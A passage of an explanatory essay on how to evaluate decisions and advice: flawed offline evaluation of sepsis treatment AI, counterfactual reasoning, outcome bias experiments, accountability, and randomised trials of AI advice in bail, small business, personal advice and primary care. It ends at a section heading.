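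Gottesman and colleagues tested methods for evaluating treatment policies, and one method rated a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors above every alternative, including the doctors' own treatment. Doctors withhold these treatments mainly from patients who are less ill, so the patients whose care matched the policy were likely to survive anyway. The researchers also examined the argument that a policy is good if patients do best when their doses match its recommendations. Their own policy passed this test, but random doses and no treatment passed it nearly as well, because sicker patients get larger doses and die more often.

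In *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), Jeter, Josef and colleagues found the same warning sign in the AI Clinician's published results, where giving no drugs usually scored higher than the doctors' treatment. They argued that the evaluation largely left the hardest cases out of the AI's score. If a patient died despite excellent care, the death counted against the doctors' policy, but it barely affected the AI's score if the AI would have treated the patient very differently, whether its advice would have helped or harmed. They also built their own version of the system, which recommended no treatment for one patient during hours of dangerously low blood pressure.

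Komorowski, Celi and colleagues replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019). They accepted that the no-drug estimate rested on the healthiest patients, but denied that the AI's score had the same fault, because the AI recommended more vasopressor than doctors gave. They also objected that their critics had used a different model and a narrower group of patients, and had picked out a single case. Those are fair objections to the reproduction, but they don't show that the original estimate was right.

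In their reply, Komorowski and colleagues conceded that little can be inferred where the AI and the doctors differ, and those are the only cases in which the AI could improve on the doctors. They also reported that in more than two-thirds of the 750 states, over 5% of doctors' decisions matched the AI's recommendation. But treatment involves a series of decisions, and at a rate of 5% each time, only one patient in 8,000 would be treated as the AI recommended three times in a row. They agreed that the system was nowhere near ready to direct treatment, and had called for clinical trials in the original paper.

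### Later medical studies

Researchers have since found similar problems with newer systems. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, tested another sepsis model on the records of 6,928 patients. The model scored 2.97 points above the doctors under weighted importance sampling (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 4.61). Among patients whose viable treatments varied widely, it scored 1.43 points below the doctors. The confidence interval for that difference included zero, but the drop from the model's performance on other patients was statistically significant.

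The team then asked five sepsis experts to rate the possible treatments in six complex cases. Always following the model would have led to an optimal choice in 31.8% of decisions, compared with 47.1% for doctors without AI advice. The experts' ratings are opinions too, and as *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* notes, a system meant to improve on current care will sometimes recommend things that doctors would not have done. Still, the model did poorly by both methods in complex cases, where doctors most need help, and its good overall score had hidden this.

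The patient's initial condition can also distort the measure of success. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, a preprint from the South Korean company JLK, used the records of 44,894 stroke patients to evaluate policies for prescribing drugs that prevent blood clots. One policy seemed to improve on the doctors by 0.0101, a small gain that chance would rarely produce (*p* = 0.0002). The score depended on patients' disability three months later, which largely reflected how severe the stroke had been. After Rhee subtracted the outcome predicted from each patient's condition on arrival, the gain fell to 0.0025, which chance could easily explain (*p* = 0.291). Rhee estimates that the correction also removes about a quarter of any real treatment effect, too little to explain a three-quarters drop in the gain.

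Hospitals also differ in what they record. The survey *Beyond Prediction* (2025) describes an attempt to transfer the AI Clinician from intensive care to emergency departments, where fewer than 1% of patients had complete data by the sixth hour. The review *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* advises treating most recommendations learned from records as hypotheses. That seems right, since these methods can suggest treatments worth testing in a trial even if they can't show that the treatments work.

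### Why one-off decisions defeat the method

Sepsis researchers have thousands of patients and a clear outcome. The firm with a product to launch is much worse off. First, it did not choose at random, so nobody knows how likely it was to launch at once. Human doctors' records lack these probabilities too, as *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) points out, but an analyst can estimate them from many similar patients. Few firms are similar enough for this, and small errors in the estimate can have large effects. If such firms launch at once 2% of the time and the analyst assumes 10%, an immediate launch gets a weight of 10 instead of 50.

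There may be no comparable firm that took the other option. The probability in the denominator is then zero, and weighting can't make up for the missing case. Exact estimates need *overlap*, meaning that every kind of case has a real chance of receiving either decision. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) assumes overlap for its exact results, and also assumes that the recorded facts account for which outcomes are missing. Without such conditions, an analyst can often give only a range. For the product that never went on sale last year, the range is the one the firm already knew, from nothing to $10 million.

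Finding more cases does not help if decision makers acted on reasons that the records omit. Suppose half of all firms have a strong product, which succeeds 80% of the time, and half have a weak one, which succeeds 40% of the time. Launch timing does not affect either rate. Managers can tell which kind they have, and 80% of those with strong products launch at once, compared with 20% of those with weak ones. Immediate launches then succeed 72% of the time and delayed launches 48%. An analyst who can't see the strength of the products would wrongly conclude that waiting lowers the chance of success by 24 points.

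This error is especially likely with strategic decisions. Boards and governments spend months gathering confidential information about their own case, and what they learn leads them to choose differently from others.

### Arguing about the missing branch

Without usable records, people can only argue about what would have happened, and historians have long disagreed about whether such arguments have any value. In *Counterfactual History*, Tetlock (2015) contrasts E. H. Carr, who thought them a parlour game, with the economic historian Robert Fogel, who saw that every claim about causes depends on a counterfactual. For example, anyone who credits Ronald Reagan with the collapse of the Soviet Union is also claiming that it would have been less likely to collapse, or would have lasted longer, under another president.

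In the early 1990s Tetlock, a psychologist who studies expert judgement, asked experts what would have happened to the Soviet Union without Reagan. Conservatives tended to think it would have survived, while liberals tended to think it would have collapsed anyway. The answers followed ideology so closely that the question could have been used to test people's political views. Both sides accepted that Reagan had nearly died in the shooting of 1981, and disagreed only about what would have happened if he had. Since nobody can check what would have happened, Tetlock compares such debates to experiments in which "you always get to invent the data in the control group".

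*Counterfactual thought experiments in world politics* (Tetlock and Belkin, 2020), a chapter first published in 1996, sets out six criteria for judging these arguments. One is that the argument should be clear about what changes and what follows. "Without Reagan" could mean that Jimmy Carter won the 1980 election or that George Bush took over in 1981, and these might have led to different policies. Another is that the steps between the change and the outcome should be consistent with one another and with the change itself, so someone who credits the outcome to Reagan's military build-up has to explain why Bush would not have continued it. The change should also disturb as few known facts as possible. Imagining that a bullet struck an inch to one side disturbs far fewer facts than imagining that the United States had no objection to communism.

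Under the remaining criteria, each step should agree with well-established theory and statistical patterns, such as how often heavy military spending has brought down other governments. Each step should have further implications that researchers can check. For example, if American spending forced the Soviet Union to reform, Soviet leaders should have expressed worry about it in their recorded discussions.

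These criteria can expose an argument that contradicts itself or conflicts with the evidence, but two opposing arguments can both satisfy them. One historian may argue that if Hitler had died in the First World War, the Second would not have happened. Another may reply that some other nationalist would have taken his place. Both start from the same small change but disagree about how much history depends on individuals. Adding detail to either story would make it more vivid but not more likely. Tetlock reports that when researchers asked people to imagine ways the Cuban missile crisis could have turned violent, the probabilities they gave to the different endings added up to far more than 100%.

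Counterfactuals about machines are more reliable because engineers can test each causal step separately. Frozen air-pressure sensors contributed to the crash of Air France flight 447, and engineers can test in a laboratory how such a sensor behaves in ice. The causal steps in a political counterfactual can rarely be tested this way. Before a decision, advisors can at least state what they expect from each option. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, has also tested counterfactual forecasts in simulated worlds, where researchers can run the option that was not chosen.

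The firm can check some steps in its argument. If a rival launched a similar product last year at a similar price, the rival's sales are evidence that customers were ready to buy. The firm still has to judge whether those customers would have bought its own product, which needed another year of work at the time.

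## How knowing the result distorts the grader

Anyone who reviews the firm's decision to wait will probably know that the product failed. This knowledge can distort the review in two ways. The reviewer may come to believe that failure was more likely than it seemed beforehand, which is *hindsight bias*. Or the reviewer may accept that the chance of success was 70% and still think less of the decision because the product failed, which is *outcome bias*.

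The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated hindsight bias in 1975. He described situations to people and asked them how likely various outcomes were. He told some of them what had happened and asked what probability they would have given without knowing it. They gave the actual outcome a higher probability than people who had not been told. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, tested whether results also affect how people judge a decision when the probabilities are fixed.

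### Five experiments with nothing hidden

In their first experiment, 20 undergraduates rated medical decisions on a scale from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). One case involved a 55-year-old man whose chest pain had forced him to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decided to operate. The students gave this decision an average rating of 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died.

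Each student rated both versions, which were spaced apart in a list of 15 cases. Many remembered their earlier answer and repeated it, which probably made the effect smaller. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether they should have taken the outcome into account. Seven said no, though all seven had rated successes higher. Four of the eight believed they had ignored the outcome, but none of them had.

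A student might suspect that a physician knew more than the description mentioned. The third experiment therefore used gambles on a fair roulette wheel, and students rated each decision from 30 to −30. A man could take $200 for certain or an 80% chance of $300. When he chose the gamble, students gave his decision an average rating of 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. When he took the $200, they also learned how the gamble would have turned out. They rated that decision 15.1 on average if the gamble would have lost, but 9.3 if it would have won. Even a grader who could see the result of the option not taken might therefore misuse that information.

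In the fifth experiment, 111 students imagined that a classmate was choosing between two decks of cards for them both, and that a red card would win each of them $20. One deck had equal numbers of red and black cards, and the other had an unknown mix. In one version, the classmate drew first from the unknown deck and then from the equal one. Switching was a better decision after a loss than after a win, because a black card from the unknown deck is a reason to leave it and a red card is a reason to stay. But after two wins, 13 students became more willing to let the classmate choose for them again and one became less willing. After two losses, three became more willing and 12 became less willing.

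Baron and Hershey suggest that people overapply the usually reliable rule that bad results come from bad decisions. A death on the operating table also draws attention to the arguments against operating, though they found only patchy evidence for this. A few students seemed to think that luck is a personal trait. One wrote that a good outcome "shows that the physician has good luck with his decisions".

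The effect was sometimes small. In the fourth experiment, students who thought outcomes were irrelevant still predicted that physicians with good results would be more competent, but by only 3.4 points on a scale from 0 to 100.

Twenty students are too few to measure an effect precisely. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case with 692 people recruited online, after publicly registering their predictions and planned analysis. Each person saw only one version. The effect size *d* is the difference between two average ratings divided by the spread of the ratings.

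| Study | Who decided | Rating after success | Rating after failure | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baron and Hershey | Physician | 0.85 | −0.05 | 0.53 |
| Baron and Hershey | Patient | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.21 |
| Aiyer and colleagues | Physician | 1.81 | 0.45 | 1.10 |
| Aiyer and colleagues | Patient | 1.76 | 0.90 | 0.77 |

The two studies' effect sizes are not strictly comparable, because people in the original study rated both versions. The replication also used a single scenario, which may produce an unusually strong effect.

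Only 44 participants said they should ignore the outcome, and they still showed the bias. Their *d* was 0.64, although with so few people the true value could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.1. Most of the others thought the outcome *should* count. Participants answered this question after giving their ratings, so some may have been defending those ratings. Even so, a firm that wants its reviewers to disregard results can't assume they will understand why.

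### Doctors and coaches

Knowing the result can sway experts too. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, asked 112 practising anaesthetists to judge the care in 21 cases where a patient had come to harm. For each case they wrote a second version that differed only in whether the injury was temporary or permanent, and they did not tell the reviewers the purpose of the study. The share of ratings that called the care appropriate fell by 31 percentage points when a temporary injury was changed to a permanent one, and rose by 28 points when a permanent injury was changed to a temporary one.

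Some of this shift may be reasonable. A reviewer who reads about a permanent injury might suspect the anaesthetist made a mistake that the file left out. The reviewers did not know that the researchers had invented the injury in half of the versions.

People who judge their own decisions can't have this suspicion, because they know what information they had when they decided. In *Sticking with What (Barely) Worked*, Lefgren, Platt and Price (2015) studied NBA basketball coaches, who choose a starting line-up for every game. A team that loses by one point has played about as well as one that wins by one point. Price explains in Behavioral Scientist's *The Blame Game* that the two have nearly identical records over the five games before and the five games after. But in data from over 20,000 games, coaches were 17% more likely to change their line-up after a close loss than after a close win.

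The coaches also reacted to the other team's luck with free throws, which are unopposed shots awarded after a foul. In one game in 2010, the Detroit Pistons made 10 of 22 free throws while the Los Angeles Clippers made 22 of 24, and the Pistons lost by six points. A coach has almost no influence over how well opponents shoot free throws, but he was about half a percentage point more likely to change his starters for the next game when opponents made 80% of them instead of 70%. According to BYU News' *Moral victories might spare you losing again*, the researchers estimated that hasty changes led to about one extra loss per team each season.

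Meier, Flepp and Franck (2023), in *Replication*, confirmed the pattern in the NBA and also found it in women's professional basketball, college basketball and American football, although it has weakened over time. A coach may also change something because owners often dismiss coaches who lose and he wants them to see him acting. In that case he is responding to his employers' outcome bias.

### When the result is fair evidence

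A grader should sometimes take results into account. Suppose the board knows that the advisor recommended waiting but never sees the research. Products fail more often after poor research, so the failure makes it more likely that the research was poor. This is why the failure in the earlier example lowered the firm's confidence in the plan from 50% to 38%. If the board has read all the research and can judge it, the failure should not change its opinion of the advice.

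A result is therefore evidence about a decision only if two conditions hold. The grader must not already know enough to tell whether the decision was good, and, given what the grader does know, the result must be more likely after a good decision than after a bad one, or the reverse. Baron and Hershey designed their cases so that the first condition failed. In ordinary life it usually holds, especially when decision makers have reason to mislead their evaluators about what they knew. An advisor, for example, can alter the account of how they reached a recommendation more easily than they can alter the sales figures.

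Results can also help with the next decision without showing whether the last one was good. Drawing a black card from the unknown deck is a reason to avoid that deck in future, but trying it was not a mistake.

Because the conditions so often hold, researchers have disagreed about whether judging by results is a bias at all. In *Judgment by outcomes*, Hershey and Baron (1992) criticised other studies of the practice for failing to establish that it was a bias, according to Lipshitz's (1995) reply, *Judgment by Outcomes*. Lipshitz objected that their argument was a probabilistic version of a logical fallacy, affirming the consequent. Here, the fallacy would be to reason that because bad decisions lead to bad results, a bad result must have come from a bad decision.

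That reasoning fails as a proof, but under the two conditions it provides sound, though often weak, evidence. Suppose nine in ten of an advisor's plans have a 70% chance of success and the rest have a 50% chance. If a plan fails, the probability that it was one of the worse ones rises from 10% to only about 16%. The anaesthetists' ratings changed much more than that, although their cases are too different for a direct comparison.

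### Lessons written after bad luck

Reviewers often finish by writing down a lesson for next time, and a lesson drawn from bad luck can make later decisions worse. Some AI agents (language models that carry out tasks with software tools) now write similar notes after each run and read them before the next. Nakayashiki (2026), in *Lessons from Luck*, tested whether such notes carry the effects of chance into later runs.

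Nakayashiki created 256 artificial situations, each with a routine task, two tools that could do it, and a log of how often each tool had succeeded in the past. In his example of the format, the task is to export sales records, and one tool has succeeded in 202 of its last 240 runs and the other in 145. For each situation, he then wrote an account of a previous run in which an agent had used either the better or the worse tool, and assigned it a success or a temporary error. A model read the account and wrote a lesson, following the published instructions of an existing system, ReasoningBank, which has one instruction for successes and another for failures.

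A fresh session of the same model then chose a tool for the next run. It saw the full log, the result of the previous run and one note. The note was either the lesson or something else, such as an irrelevant fact about the task. The log alone was enough to choose well, and the better tool's lead was too large for one more result to overturn.

Eleven models gave 90,084 answers. After the better tool failed by chance, they chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time if they read the lesson written from that failure. They did so 0.4% of the time with either an irrelevant note or a lesson written from a success. The failure alone hardly affected their choices.

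Qwen 3.8 Max chose the worse tool in 39.1% of these cases, while Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did. One of Claude Opus 5.5's lessons described a single failure as "expected variance (roughly 1 in 8 runs)".

The lesson's effect was 4.2 percentage points in the half of situations where the log included a statement that failures were independent one-off events, and 18.1 points in the half where it did not. Without that statement, a failure could be a sign that the better tool had developed a fault, so choosing the other tool was not clearly an error. Most of the average effect came from these ambiguous cases, although even there the lesson gave the model no new observations.

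Lucky successes distorted later choices much less. After the worse tool happened to succeed, models chose it again 0.4% of the time with the lesson and 0.3% with an irrelevant note. Nakayashiki suggests, but has not tested, that the instruction for failures may explain the difference. Under that instruction, the model reflects on why the run failed and how to prevent this in future, which assumes that something was wrong with how the agent did the task. Similarly, Baron and Hershey point out that we do not usually set up commissions of inquiry into policies that turn out well.

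Two changes to the instructions helped. Adding three sentences telling the model to judge the decision by what the agent knew beforehand reduced the 11.6% to 7.5%. Using one neutral instruction after both successes and failures, with permission to say that nothing needed to change, reduced it to 3.1%. Neither worked for every model. Mistral Large 4 did slightly worse with the first change and barely improved with the second. No failure in the experiment indicated a real fault, so the changes might also stop a model from noticing when a tool has broken.

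The experiment has other limits. Each model read a single lesson once and chose between two tools without running either. Nakayashiki did not test a note that described the failure again without giving advice, so reading about the failure twice may account for part of the effect. He registered the design in advance and published the records. However, language models did most of the work under his direction, including the reviews, and no outside researcher has assessed the experiment.

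### Hiding the result and recording the reasons

Telling graders to disregard the result is easy but may not work, since the students who already believed they should disregard it were still biased. Reminding graders of the decision maker's reasons may help more. Aiyer and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Sezer and others in which drawing attention to a decision maker's intentions before the rating reduced outcome bias. For hospitals, the Credentialing Resource Center's *Reduce outcome bias through focused reviewer questions* recommends giving each reviewer specific questions about how staff treated the patient. This is professional advice, and the publisher offers no trial to support it.

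A more thorough remedy is to hide the result. A colleague could prepare a file that stops at the moment of decision, and the reviewer would grade the decision from that. Hospitals would have to mix in cases that went well, because a reviewer who was sent only disasters could guess the result.

The evidence for hiding results from graders is mostly indirect. Caplan and colleagues changed only the injury and the ratings changed, so hiding the injury would have stopped it from affecting the ratings. But neither Baron and Hershey's bypass experiment nor its replication included a group that rated the decision without knowing the result, so they do not show whether success raises ratings, failure lowers them, or both.

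Hiding the result also discards any fair evidence it contains. A reviewer could avoid most of this loss by grading the decision first and learning the result afterwards. If the product failed for a reason missing from the file, the reviewer could then ask whether the advisor knew about it.

None of this works unless the file shows what the advisor thought at the time. A *decision record* is a dated note, written before the result is known, of the options, the estimated probabilities and the reasons. In the launch example it would contain the 70% and the 50%, the research behind them and any warning about a rival. The record counters hindsight bias because anyone who later claims that the advisor should have seen a 70% chance of failure has to explain what was wrong with the original estimate. It also shows the grader more of what the decision maker knew, so the grader has less to infer from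 the result.

A record alone will not remove outcome bias. Baron and Hershey's students had the options and probabilities in front of them, about as much as a perfect record could provide, and still marked decisions by their results. A firm would do better to give the record to a reviewer who does not yet know what happened.

### Accountability for process

Employers can also choose whether to hold an advisor responsible for how the launch went (*outcome accountability*) or for how the advisor reached the recommendation (*process accountability*). Process accountability seems fairer, since an advisor can control the research but can't prevent a recession.

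Accountability does not always improve judgement. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed a large body of research on when it reduces bias, has no effect or makes bias worse. Three later experiments in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (2011) compared accountability for how a decision is made with accountability for its result. Process accountability consistently improved judgement in simple tasks, where each piece of information counts separately. The advantage disappeared in complex tasks, where the meaning of one piece depends on the others. Strategic decisions are usually complex in this way. For example, a rival's price cut could be a reason to launch quickly or to stay out, depending on how much money the rival has.

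Holding advisors accountable for their process can also lead to box-ticking. If the firm requires two market studies and three scenarios, an advisor can supply them all after deciding what to recommend. Intelligence agencies have a similar problem, because politicians blame them both for missing threats and for raising false alarms. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, argue that this alternating blame rewards "bureaucratic symbolism" over real reform, and they propose measures of accuracy that opposing political camps could accept. A checklist can keep people from straying too far from the rules but encourage them to follow the rules too closely. Patil, Tetlock and Mellers (2017) describe these two opposite errors in *Accountability Systems and Group Norms*.

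Outcome accountability can work better when there are many outcomes. In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters in a ten-month tournament to different kinds of accountability. They found that a focus on outcomes had long-term benefits in an uncertain and changing environment, although earlier research had warned that it tends to harm judgement. The forecasters answered one question after another and could learn from the results, whereas the advisor on the product launch has a single failure to answer for. The firm could still hold that advisor to account for any checkable predictions in the memo.

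## Randomised trials of advice

A firm can launch a particular product only once, but a public agency that supports thousands of small firms can test whether an advisor is worth paying for. The agency offers the advisor to a randomly chosen half of the firms and later compares the two groups' results. Random selection makes the groups alike on average in everything except the offer, including strengths nobody has recorded, so the agency doesn't need to know how any single firm would have done otherwise.

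In this trial, the agency repeats the offer of advice. The trial estimates how much that source of advice helps on average, but it cannot show whether the recommendation given to any one firm was right.

### Being offered advice and following it

People often ignore advice, so offering it and following it can have very different effects. Suppose the advisor writes a memo for every firm. Among the firms whose memo recommends waiting a year, the agency sends the memo to a random half. As before, 70% of delayed launches succeed and 50% of immediate ones do. Of the firms that receive the memo, 60% wait, compared with 30% of those that don't. The success rates of the two groups are then 62% and 56%.

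The gap of six percentage points is the effect of the offer, which trial statisticians call the *intention-to-treat* effect. It is the right figure for an agency deciding whether to keep paying the advisor, since it can't force firms to obey. To estimate the effect of following the advice, the agency divides this gap by the share of firms whose choice the memo changed:

effect of following = (62% − 56%) / (60% − 30%) = 20 percentage points.

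This figure applies only to firms that waited because of the memo, not to firms that would have waited anyway or would have launched whatever the memo said. The calculation assumes that the memo affects results only through the decision to wait. If reading it also led some firms to correct their prices, the formula would wrongly count that gain as an effect of waiting. The calculation also assumes that no firm launches at once just because an advisor told it to wait.

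Simply comparing firms that followed the advice with firms that ignored it would be misleading, because chance did not create those two groups.

### Judges with and without a risk score

In the Dane County bail experiment, judges saw an algorithm's risk score and recommendation in only a random half of the 1,891 first-arrest cases that Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed. Defendants did not know whether the judge had seen the score, so the score could affect their behaviour only through the judge's decision.

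The researchers classed each decision as correct or wrong by what the defendant would do if released without a deposit. Releasing someone who then misses a court date is an error, and so is requiring cash bail from someone who would have appeared. They repeated the error count for new crimes and for new violent crimes, so the same decision could be correct by one measure and wrong by another.

Because of selective labels, a court can't see when it has required cash bail from someone who would have appeared if released. A randomised trial can still measure how advice changes the number of these errors. Suppose judges see a score for one group of 1,000 defendants but not for another. Without the score, they release 650 people who appear in court and 110 who don't. With it, they release 670 who appear and 115 who don't, which is five more missed dates. Because defendants were assigned to the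 groups at random, each group contains about the same number of people, *T*, who would appear if released. The judges therefore required cash bail unnecessarily from *T* − 650 people without the score and *T* − 670 with it. That is about 20 fewer with the score, whatever *T* is, so the total number of errors falls by about 15.

In the real data, seeing the score made no significant difference to the judges' errors on any of the three measures. It also changed few decisions. Judges' decisions differed from the recommendation in 30% of cases when they had not seen it and in about 25% when they had. A score can do little to reduce errors if judges mostly agree with it already and overrule it when they don't.

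The trial had no group in which the algorithm decided alone, so it compares the judges with the best and worst performance the algorithm could have had, given the data. The algorithm was harsher than the judges and would more often have required cash bail unnecessarily, especially from non-white defendants.

Whether that makes it worse overall depends on how much each kind of error matters. For violent crime, the judges did better than the algorithm if an unnecessary cash bail counts at least 0.35 times as much as releasing someone who commits a violent offence. For missed court dates, the threshold was 1.63. If the two errors matter equally, the judges' advantage on missed dates is therefore uncertain, although the paper's introduction describes it as significant. The algorithm was not clearly better at any weighting from 0.01 to 100.

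Ben-Michael and colleagues also gave Llama 3, a language model, the same facts about each defendant that the scoring formula uses and asked it to choose. It too required unnecessary cash bail more often than the judges did, and it made more errors overall. Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024, so the result is weak evidence about current models. The model also saw only 12 characteristics, while the judge conducted the hearing and could learn other things about the defendant.

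The researchers acknowledge a weakness in the definition of a correct decision. It counts cash bail as correct for people who would commit a new offence whether or not they had to pay, even though bail does not prevent the offence. The results were also interim, from about 40% of the cases in the full trial.

### A business assistant for Kenyan entrepreneurs

Bail decisions are all of one kind, but Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, tested advice on whatever problems small business owners chose to raise. They gave a random selection of Kenyan entrepreneurs access to an assistant built on GPT-4 and compared their revenues and profits with those of the others. An early abstract by Otis and colleagues describes a five-month experiment with 640 entrepreneurs, whereas a later summary from the HBS AI Institute at Harvard mentions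 over 300.

The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports no detectable average effect on revenues or profits. But the assistant made businesses that had been doing badly before the experiment perform nearly 10% worse, and it may have improved the performance of those that had been doing well by over 15%.

Because the researchers measured performance before assigning access, the comparison within each group is still randomised. It is less precise than the overall comparison because each group is smaller. In an earlier version, Otis and colleagues estimated the low performers' loss at about 8%.

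The two groups asked similar questions and received similar advice. The researchers attribute the difference in effects to which advice the entrepreneurs followed. That is plausible, because an assistant typically offers several suggestions and a struggling owner may be worse at telling which ones suit the business. But the trial did not randomise which suggestions people adopted, so the evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence that the effects differed.

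### Personal advice from a chatbot

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of AI, asked whether people follow a chatbot's advice and whether the advice helps them. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) recruited a representative sample of 2,302 UK residents. Each participant chose a topic from health, careers and relationships, then talked with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of nine versions of the conversation. In eight, the chatbot discussed the chosen topic, with different instructions about safety, about how practical to be and about using the person's details. In the ninth, the control, it talked about hobbies.

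Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the advice. People were about as likely to follow advice with large or irreversible consequences as trivial advice. The rate was 77.7% when the chatbot had their personal details and 73.6% when it didn't.

People who said they had followed the advice reported a larger improvement in well-being than people who said they hadn't, by 0.11 points on a combined score. This difference may not be an effect of the advice, because the control group showed a similar one: those who followed tips about their hobbies improved by 0.17 points more than those who didn't. People who act on suggestions may be more motivated to change their lives, or more inclined to tell researchers what they think the study expects.

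The randomised comparison showed no lasting benefit. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than people who had talked about hobbies. By the follow-up, the difference was 0.02 points (95% interval −0.07 to 0.04).

This does not show that the advice was useless, because the control group received advice too. Their conversations were about hobbies, but 59.5% of them said they had followed some advice from the chatbot. The study had no group that went without a chatbot conversation. Well-being after three weeks is also a poor measure of some good decisions. A person who takes sound advice to retrain for a new career may be tired and short of money at that point.

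### AI Consult in Nairobi

Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) introduce their registered trial in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery* by observing that studies of language models in medicine are typically retrospective. Penda Health, which runs a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, has twice tested a tool called AI Consult on its patients. The tool reads a clinician's notes during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The clinician must acknowledge a red alert but can leave the decision unchanged.

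*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the first study, which covered nearly 40,000 visits. Penda randomly gave half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics access to the tool, AI Consult. After some clinicians left, 57 had access and 49 did not. Independent physicians graded the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used the tool. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

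In the first month, clinicians with the tool often failed to correct the problem behind a red alert, and did little better than those who never saw the alerts. Penda responded with coaching and told each clinician in the AI group how they compared with colleagues. The reported improvement is therefore the combined effect of the tool and a campaign to get clinicians to use it. OpenAI, whose model the tool runs on, funded the study, and several of its employees co-wrote it.

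Patients' own reports showed less of a difference between the groups. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a gap that could be due to chance. Fewer than 40% of patients answered these calls.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues published a second, more demanding study, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026. They randomised 103 clinicians at 16 clinics and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. They had registered the trial, and their main measure was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts.

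Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of those whose clinicians did not. But the clinics contributed very different numbers of patients to the two groups. One clinic supplied 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the other, while a second supplied 310 and 723. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the researchers estimated that the tool reduced the odds of failure by 23%, with a 95% confidence interval from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase. In absolute terms, the interval ran from 13 fewer failures to one more per 1,000 patients.

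The notes did improve again. In a review of 2,000 visits, experts were more likely to agree that the diagnosis and treatment plan were appropriate when the clinician had AI Consult. NIHR Birmingham BRC, a research centre with two members among the trial's authors, reported this improvement in the headline of its news item, *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026), and the patients' results in the text.

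The trial also shows that clinicians often follow advice only partly or not at all. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% of them as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. The clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts thought the clinician's response to the advice was justified in only 28.4% of cases. Better use of the tool might have helped patients more, but the trial did not test that.

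### Where chance entered each study

Chance decided who had access, or which conversation they had, in all five studies. It never decided who followed the advice.

| Study | What chance assigned | Comparison | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben-Michael and colleagues | 1,891 bail cases | Judge with or without a risk score | No significant change in errors |
| Otis and colleagues | Kenyan entrepreneurs | With or without a GPT-4 assistant | No detectable average change in revenue or profit |
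| Luettgau and colleagues | 2,302 UK residents | Chat about a problem or about hobbies | No lasting difference in well-being |
| Korom and colleagues | 106 clinicians | With or without AI Consult | 16% fewer diagnostic and 13% fewer treatment errors |
| Agweyu and colleagues | 103 clinicians | With or without AI Consult | No significant change in treatment failure |

In both Penda studies, clinicians from the two groups worked in the same buildings. Those without the tool could learn from colleagues who used it, which would make the groups more alike and hide part of any benefit. Assigning whole clinics to one group or the other would reduce this problem, but it would leave only about 16 clinics to compare. In the second study, a software error also gave some clinicians in the control group access to the tool for a while.

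### Bad advice inside a good average

Suppose 50% of firms succeed without an advisor and 60% succeed with one. The trial results would be the same whether the advisor rescued ten of every 100 firms and harmed none, or rescued 50 and ruined 40.

Luettgau and colleagues looked for individual harm by counting people whose answers about depression or anxiety moved from the normal range into the range that suggests a clinical problem. About 6–8% did so, at similar rates in every version of the conversation. This is evidence against widespread harm, but the rates would also be similar if the advice moved some people into the clinical range and kept an equal number out of it. The researchers had also built a filter that replaced potentially harmful replies before anyone saw them. Without it, 22 participants would have received at least one, so the results apply to a chatbot with an unusual safeguard.

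Dividing people by a characteristic known in advance can reveal some of the differences that an average hides, as it did in Kenya. If the two groups there were the same size, a 10% loss in one and a 15% gain in the other would average to a 2.5% gain, too small for most trials to detect. A firm considering the assistant would want to know which group it belonged to. But researchers can only divide people by characteristics they recorded, and each division leaves fewer cases in each group.

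A trial also measures the combined effect of the advisor and the user. The Kenyan assistant gave similar advice to both groups but had opposite effects on them, so the advice alone can't explain the results. The combined effect is what matters to someone deciding whether to provide the assistant. But a developer trying to improve it also needs to know whether a poor result came from bad advice, or from people picking the wrong parts of it or ignoring it. Telling these apart takes extra evidence, such as the experts' ratings of red alerts at Penda.

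### Faster measures and older models

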